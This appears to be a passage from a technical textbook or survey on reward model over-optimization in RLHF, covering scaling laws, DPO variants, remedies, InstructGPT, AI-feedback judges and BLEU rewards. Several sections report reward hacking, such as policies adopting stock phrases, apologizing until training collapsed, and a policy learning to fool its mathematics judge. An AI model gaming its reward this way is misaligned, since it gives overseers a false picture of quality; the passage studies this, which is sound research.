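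### Why quality can fall

One possibility is that very large errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call an error distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose this probability is 1/x², so that one output in a million has an error above 1,000. A policy could write such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behave exactly like the starting model. Its average reward would rise by about 10 or more, at a cost of roughly

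0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) = 0.09 nats.

A policy can raise its average learned reward by about 10 if just 0.1% of its outputs have reward errors above 10,000, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.01 nats. For the same gain, the KL penalty shrinks toward zero as the errors grow, and the outputs are on average no better than the starting model's. Selecting outputs by score has a similar result. Average quality first rises with the score threshold, but if the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, it eventually returns to the starting level because nearly every top score comes from a huge error.

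The researchers prove that if the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, lowering β raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper bound.

Researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores mostly looked close to normally distributed, although the larger model's results on random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have added more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore seem to be light-tailed, which makes heavy-tailed error an unlikely explanation for over-optimization in ordinary language models.

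Independent error, even with heavy tails, also can't explain summaries that are worse than the supervised baseline's. If errors are unrelated to quality, a high score is never evidence of low quality, so selecting for high scores can't push average quality below where it started. The summaries with "pls halp" look far worse than the baseline's, so the features that raise the score must be making summaries like these worse.

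Over-optimization can happen when a policy's output no longer resembles the text that labelers judged. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy can then keep lengthening its answers after length stops helping. They think such failures outside the training data cause most of the decline in their experiments. The stock phrases fit this explanation well, since the comparisons probably contained nothing like them.

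### Scaling laws from a synthetic judge

Measuring the decline with people is expensive. Distinguishing a policy that wins 65% of comparisons from one that wins 60% takes about 750 comparisons for each, and a detailed curve needs many such points for every reward model. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized language models against a proxy, on general instructions rather than summarization, and recorded the gold score along the way.

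They express the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. With R for the gain in gold score, the curves fit

best-of-N: R = d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods, and β is unrelated to the KL penalty. Roughly, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly errors offset that improvement.

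Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Putting these values back into the formulas gives the heights:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at the peak | α²/(4β²) | e^(2α/β − 2) |
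| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| Back at the starting score | at 4 times the peak's KL | at 7.4 times the peak's KL |

(The paper labels its predicted maximum scores for best-of-N as α/(2β), but that is where the peak lies, not its height.)

With α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-N, for example, the gold score would peak at 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. The gain would be gone at 25 nats, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion samples. Best-of-N is therefore hard to over-optimize badly by accident. With α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning, the score would peak at 20 nats and the gain would be gone at 148 nats, which a training run with a weak KL penalty can easily reach.

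The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Its predictions held up, which is better evidence than a good fit to data already collected. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. The researchers picked it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, but its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the starting model.

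Over-optimization can be uneven on a single question. When a model was asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest among 10 answers. Among 100 answers, the highest-scoring one was about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy scored the tornado answer 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, but the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. Among 30,000 answers, the proxy scored highest an answer about potholes that let water damage passing vehicles. The gold model scored this answer 0.55, higher than the correct one. The gold model is thus fallible too, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

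The experiments also leave out any difference between what labelers choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues in which a simulated robot hand learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A gold model that made the same mistake as the labelers would score this as a success. The gold model's labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike those of the 2020 labelers. The gold and proxy models may also share errors because both were derived from GPT-3. People might therefore see a decline earlier than the curves suggest.

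### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models had higher peaks and slower declines. So did those trained on more comparisons, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but training on 8,000 different ones helped a lot.

Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores. One might have expected the larger policy to over-optimize the proxy sooner.

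The KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't improve the best gold score available there, so runs with a penalty looked better than they were. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. If this holds elsewhere, saved copies from a single long run could replace the several policies of the 2020 experiment. The researchers warn that the result may depend heavily on their training settings. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement, so the policy was somewhat restrained even in their runs without a penalty.

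Collecting new comparisons should do more, because it brings the policy's new outputs into the reward model's training data. Under two simplifying assumptions, that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds gives

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The benefit is β d log k. With the illustrative constants for reinforcement learning, dividing the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.8 to 4.3. That is probably too optimistic, since under the formula the gains keep growing as the rounds become shorter and more numerous. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds in simulations with a gold reward model. Over-optimization shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from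 the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limits how far the policy can be optimized.

Stiennon and colleagues used this remedy in 2020. About 12,000 of the roughly 17,600 comparisons they added for their final reward models involved a summary by a policy trained against rm3. More than 4,000 of these compared two summaries by the policy at 19 nats, the furthest of the three they list. The labelers' judgments could thus train the next reward model to give lower scores to the bad habits the policy had newly developed.

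### Over-optimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimization also occurs with DPO, even though DPO trains a policy directly on the comparisons. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR comparisons, using DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with the references.

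For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With a low β, the policies often did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse, so testing only the final model would have missed the best version. The smallest model diverged furthest and got worse almost immediately.

IPO was the least affected, and its 6.9-billion-parameter version showed little or no decline. The loss functions may explain why. Let z be β times the difference between the two log probability ratios in the DPO loss, so that a larger z means a stronger preference for the chosen summary. DPO minimizes −log σ(z), which keeps falling as z grows, while IPO minimizes (z − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1. At z = 3, DPO still pushes z higher even though its loss is only 0.05, while IPO has a loss of 4 and pushes z back toward 1.

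Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well. They had found that shape for best-of-N, so we can't tell from these results whether the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is needed.

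Over-optimization can occur here because the comparisons cover only a few of the possible summaries. Suppose a post has only three possible summaries, A, B and C. One labeler chose A over B, another chose B over A, and nobody judged C. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have gained or lost probability by the same factor. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time meets this condition, but so does one that writes C almost every time. With real text, unjudged summaries vastly outnumber judged ones. In a small artificial task, the researchers confirmed that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data.

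The usual training statistics gave little warning of the decline in win rate. A DPO policy's loss was almost unrelated to its win rate, and so was how accurately its implied reward ranked the comparisons. A version of DPO that corrects for length, tested in case the policies were simply learning to write more, changed the relationship between KL and win rate but did not prevent the decline.

### Newer warning signs and remedies

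Learned rewards still produce stock phrases. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, a 2026 paper, describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the policy computes the next token. These differ considerably between stages of training even for the same question and answer, so a change in the policy may be detectable in them before it appears in the text.

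In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) examine the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the reward responds to small changes in the policy's parameters. They argue that false rewards tend to form sharp peaks, because if two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one score is probably wrong. In one of their experiments, a small language model (the policy) solved school mathematics problems, and another, which had the correct answers, judged its work. The gradient norm rose just as the policy learned to fool the judge and the policy's real accuracy collapsed.

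They turned this sign into a remedy by maximizing

average reward − γ × (gradient norm)²,

where γ sets the strength of the second term. This steers training toward answers whose scores don't depend on tiny details, without tying the policy to its starting model. It outperformed a KL penalty in several kinds of task, including a higher win rate with GPT models as judges when the reward was a learned model of human preferences. On TL;DR, they also got better results by periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty with a newer copy of the policy, which led to flatter regions where the reward model was more accurate.

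The theory behind this assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. The researchers also point out that a region can be flat and still wrong. A stock phrase that raises the score of nearly every summary, whatever the surrounding words, might be an example.

Other groups train several reward models and penalize outputs on which the models disagree, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that one kind of remedy is not enough, because limiting optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward and reshaping the reward doesn't protect it from very aggressive optimization. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still recommends testing the final system with human judgments that were not used in training. Ideally, these should come from people other than the training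 labelers.

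## Extending the procedure from summaries to general assistants

Summarizing Reddit posts was a convenient first task for learning from human judgments. A TL;DR summary has at most 48 tokens, so a labeler can judge it within minutes and check each statement against the post. The researchers could also set the standard themselves, because people mostly agree about what makes a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues thought the method could work for dialogue, translation, question answering and music, and they were especially interested in tasks whose results people can't easily evaluate. OpenAI's next two projects were harder, one because a book is too long for a labeler to check and the other because most requests to an assistant come without a source text or an agreed standard.

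### Judging a book in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters to summarize whole novels. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents this as a test of methods for tasks that people find difficult or slow to judge. Reading a book took a labeler more than 12 hours on average, and writing a summary took at least another hour. In the time labelers spent on about 100,000 shorter summaries and comparisons, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

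A program splits the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one in up to 128 tokens. The program joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, the model summarizes each group, and the process repeats until one summary covers the whole book. An average book has about 200 passages and usually needs three rounds of joining. The same model writes the summaries at every level, and its input includes earlier summaries from the same level so that it can follow the story.

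Labelers judge each summary only against the model's input at that step. This takes minutes, but they can't tell if the input leaves out something important. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that it was for marriage. A labeler with the same passage could easily accept this mistake, which could then spread to the summaries built on it.

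To test the full summaries, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best 175-billion-parameter model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but people's summaries were rated much higher on average. Many of the models' full-book summaries read like lists of events, and they got lower ratings than summaries at any single level, as one would expect if errors accumulate.

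The project also included the baseline that had been too expensive in 2020. The same labelers wrote summaries of passages and compared the model's summaries, so the researchers could see which was the better use of their time. For a 6-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning with 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as imitating 10,000 written summaries. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat imitating 20,000. A comparison took 1.8 minutes and a written summary 6.5, so 10,000 of each required about 1,380 hours of work, while 20,000 written summaries required about 2,170. Comparisons were therefore a better use of labelers' time than writing more summaries, at least once the model had several thousand good ones to imitate.

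Labelers preferred longer summaries, so Wu and colleagues asked them to judge how well each summary used its length. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. Stock phrases were still a problem. At one point, a policy strongly favored summaries that began by saying that some character "reflects". The researchers therefore started each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model instead of the previous policy.

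### From summaries to instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's models. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. Nearly half of the requests asked for some kind of original text, such as a story or an advertisement, and only 4.2% asked for a summary. The steps stayed the same as in 2020, with these differences in scale and content:

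| | Reddit summaries, 2020 | Books, 2021 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples to imitate | About 117,000 summaries by Reddit users | Summaries by labelers | Responses by labelers to about 13,000 prompts |
| Judgments | 64,832 comparisons of two summaries | Comparisons among two or three summaries | Rankings of 4 to 9 responses to about 33,000 prompts |
| Policy sizes (parameters) | 1.3B and 6.7B | 6B and 175B | 1.3B, 6B and 175B |
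| Longest output | 48 tokens | 384 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |
| PPO episodes | 1,000,000 | Up to 200,000 | 256,000 |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | Mostly 0.02 | 0.02 |

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,000 rankings therefore contain between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. They are worth less than the same number of separate comparisons because each response appears in K − 1 of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping each prompt's pairs together and averaging the loss over them:

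L = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the higher-ranked response in a pair, y_l is the lower-ranked one, and the sum runs over all the pairs. With two responses, this is the pairwise loss of 2020. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters served all three policies, since training a 175-billion-parameter one could be unstable.

Reinforcement learning also made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. A model that only writes summaries can afford this, but a general assistant can't. The researchers added a term to the objective, which became

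average of R(x, y) + γ × average of log π(z),

where R(x, y) is the reward minus the KL penalty, as in 2020, z is text from GPT-3's original training data, and γ is 27.8. The new term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well. It reduced the losses on all the tests, though some remained. Raising β instead lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the reading-comprehension scores.

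Labelers preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparisons and reinforcement learning account for only part of these results, because InstructGPT was also trained on examples the labelers wrote and GPT-3 was not. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate those examples.

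Labelers who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had. This partly answers the objection that the 2020 evaluation relied on the people who provided the training comparisons, although the new labelers came from the same labeling companies.

### Answers without a source or a shared standard

Only about a fifth of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model restricted the answer to information in the prompt. On such tasks, labelers could still check the answer against the text, and they found made-up information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. For other factual requests, labelers had to know the facts or look them up. Ouyang and colleagues generally told them to skip requests they lacked the expertise to judge, so the reward model probably learned least about the answers that were hardest to check.

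Good answers were also harder to define. The labelers had to guess what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, and the request could be harmful. The researchers told them to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward and the test measured somewhat different things. The researchers write that InstructGPT follows the preferences of about 40 contractors, of the OpenAI staff who instructed them, and of the customers who supplied the prompts, but they don't claim that these are the right people to decide.

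Labelers nevertheless agreed with one another about 73% of the time, much as in 2020. The new labelers, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77% of the time. But people who follow the same instructions can agree on a bad answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, and listed the cannonball's size, weight and density among the unknowns. The researchers suspect that such hedging arose because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. The copying policies of 2019 may have had a similar origin.

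### AI judges in place of labelers

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) tested whether a language model could replace the labelers. Using the TL;DR comparisons from 2020, they trained one reward model on the labelers' choices and another on the choices of PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model. They then used each reward model to train a much smaller policy with a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO.

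PaLM 2 read the post, two summaries and some instructions, and explained which summary it considered better. The researchers then took the probabilities that it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the summaries could affect the answer, they repeated this with the order reversed and averaged the results. Each label was therefore a probability p that summary A was better, and the loss became

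L = −p log P(A over B) − (1 − p) log P(B over A).

If p is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the reward model also gives A a 60% chance, which requires only a small difference in scores. The 2020 loss, by contrast, counted hesitant and confident choices equally.

The two kinds of feedback worked about equally well. People preferred summaries from the AI-feedback policy to those from the supervised baseline 71% of the time, and summaries from the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. In direct comparisons between the two policies, they preferred each one's summaries half the time. The researchers estimate that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

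PaLM 2 Large agreed with the 2020 labelers on 78% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73 to 77% agreement that the 2020 team had measured among people, but they tested the model only on pairs where the labeler had been highly confident, so the comparison favors the model. Giving the model detailed written criteria, like those that human labelers receive, raised agreement only from 76.1% to 77.4%, and also asking for an explanation raised it to 78.0%. Giving the model eight sample judgments to follow lowered agreement to 69.8%.

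The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people only 62.7% of the time, but a policy trained on its labels still beat the supervised baseline in 68% of comparisons. The researchers also had this small judge score summaries directly during training, without a reward model. It rated each summary from 1 to 10, and the reward was based on the average rating,

s = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10),

where P(i) is the probability it gave to rating i. People preferred the resulting summaries to those of the policy trained through a reward model 60% of the time. One likely reason is that the judge, unlike a reward model, had not trained on the starting model's summaries and so did not go out of date as the policy changed. A policy can still learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

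The researchers noticed that some AI-feedback summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the post didn't ask that. The smaller reward model of 2020 had favored a similar closing question, so replacing human labelers with AI doesn't necessarily remove this sort of error. The human-feedback policy also made errors, such as giving a writer's age as 20 when the post didn't mention it. In a blind rating of 70 examples, the two policies did not differ significantly in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

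### Checkable answers and word overlap

Some tasks need no judge of quality. For a mathematics problem, a program can set the reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *BLEUBERI* that researchers have found such simple rewards surprisingly effective in mathematics and have tried similar ones for medical reasoning and story generation. The reward is still only as reliable as the check, and the policy in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment learned to fool its judge.

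Requests for advice or a story have no single correct answer to check. Chang and colleagues (Yapei Chang's group, not the one that compared DPO with PPO on TL;DR) instead used BLEU, the overlap measure from translation research. With p₁ to p₄ for the shares of the response's single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four that also occur in a reference,

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

B penalizes short responses. It is 1 if the response is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the response. If the four shares are 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, their geometric mean is 0.35. If the response has 80 words and the reference has 100, B is 0.78, so BLEU is 0.78 × 0.35 = 0.27. When there are several references, a word sequence can match any of them.

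The researchers first tested BLEU on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Language models wrote the references. With five references, BLEU agreed with users' choices 74.2% of the time. Two strong reward models agreed 76.7% and 77.6% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the second), and always choosing the longer answer agreed 65.1% of the time. ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU.

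Agreement depended heavily on the quality of the references. A single reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave only 60.9%, which is worse than choosing by length. References much longer than the answers also lowered agreement, probably because the many unmatched words obscured the difference between the answers. Agreement with reward models was poor on mathematics and reasoning, where two correct answers can look quite different.

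They then trained three small language models using GRPO, with BLEU as the reward. The model writes eight responses to each prompt, and GRPO, which needs no value network, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. This resembles the 2017 method of Paulus and colleagues, which compared two summaries of the same article. They selected 5,000 training prompts from a pool of 50,000, mostly writing tasks, choosing those on which the untrained model's BLEU scores were lowest. People had written 45% of the pool's references, and language models the rest.

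The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, judged by GPT-4.1 mini. The last column shows scores for the version that each model's developer had trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before training | Imitating references | BLEU reward | Reward model | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 39.6 |
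| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU came close to the reward model in all three cases, and scoring with it was up to 48 times as fast. For Llama, however, imitating the references worked best, so reinforcement learning added nothing there with either reward. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the Qwen models' gains with BLEU came from the reward.

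Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of responses from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had been used to train each one. One rated the BLEU-trained response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second co-author may have preferred the responses trained with the reward model more often than the BLEU-trained ones. In an automatic check of factual claims, the BLEU-trained model did better on two of three sets of questions, with no clear difference on the third.

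### Why overlap worked in 2025

These results contradict the broad claim that word overlap is useless as a reward for open-ended writing, but not the 2019 finding that ROUGE was a poor guide on CNN/DM. The 2019 test used one reference per article, usually a few bullet points that often left out something important. Weak references also made overlap a weak signal in the 2025 paper.

The pairs being compared also differed. Chatbot Arena's users compare answers from two different models, which can be far apart in quality, while Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE on pairs of summaries from the same model. Length alone predicted 65.1% of users' choices on Chatbot Arena, but at most 56.9% of labelers' choices on TL;DR. BLEU's 74.2% is therefore not directly comparable with ROUGE's 57%, though BLEU beat length by nine points and ROUGE barely beat it.

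The small models trained in 2025 also had a lot to learn from their references, whereas the Reddit policies of 2020 already wrote better summaries than their references. A learned reward can still favor improvements after a policy's outputs become better than its references, as long as the reward model can detect those improvements.

Strong references still depend on human judgments, because models such as Claude and GPT-4o learned from people's preferences during training. A policy that learns to match their answers benefits from those judgments indirectly. The BLEU experiments also involved much less optimization than the 2020 project. One pass through 5,000 prompts with eight responses each produces 40,000 responses, while each of the 2020 PPO runs produced a million summaries, so it is unclear how far a policy could raise its BLEU score before its answers got worse.
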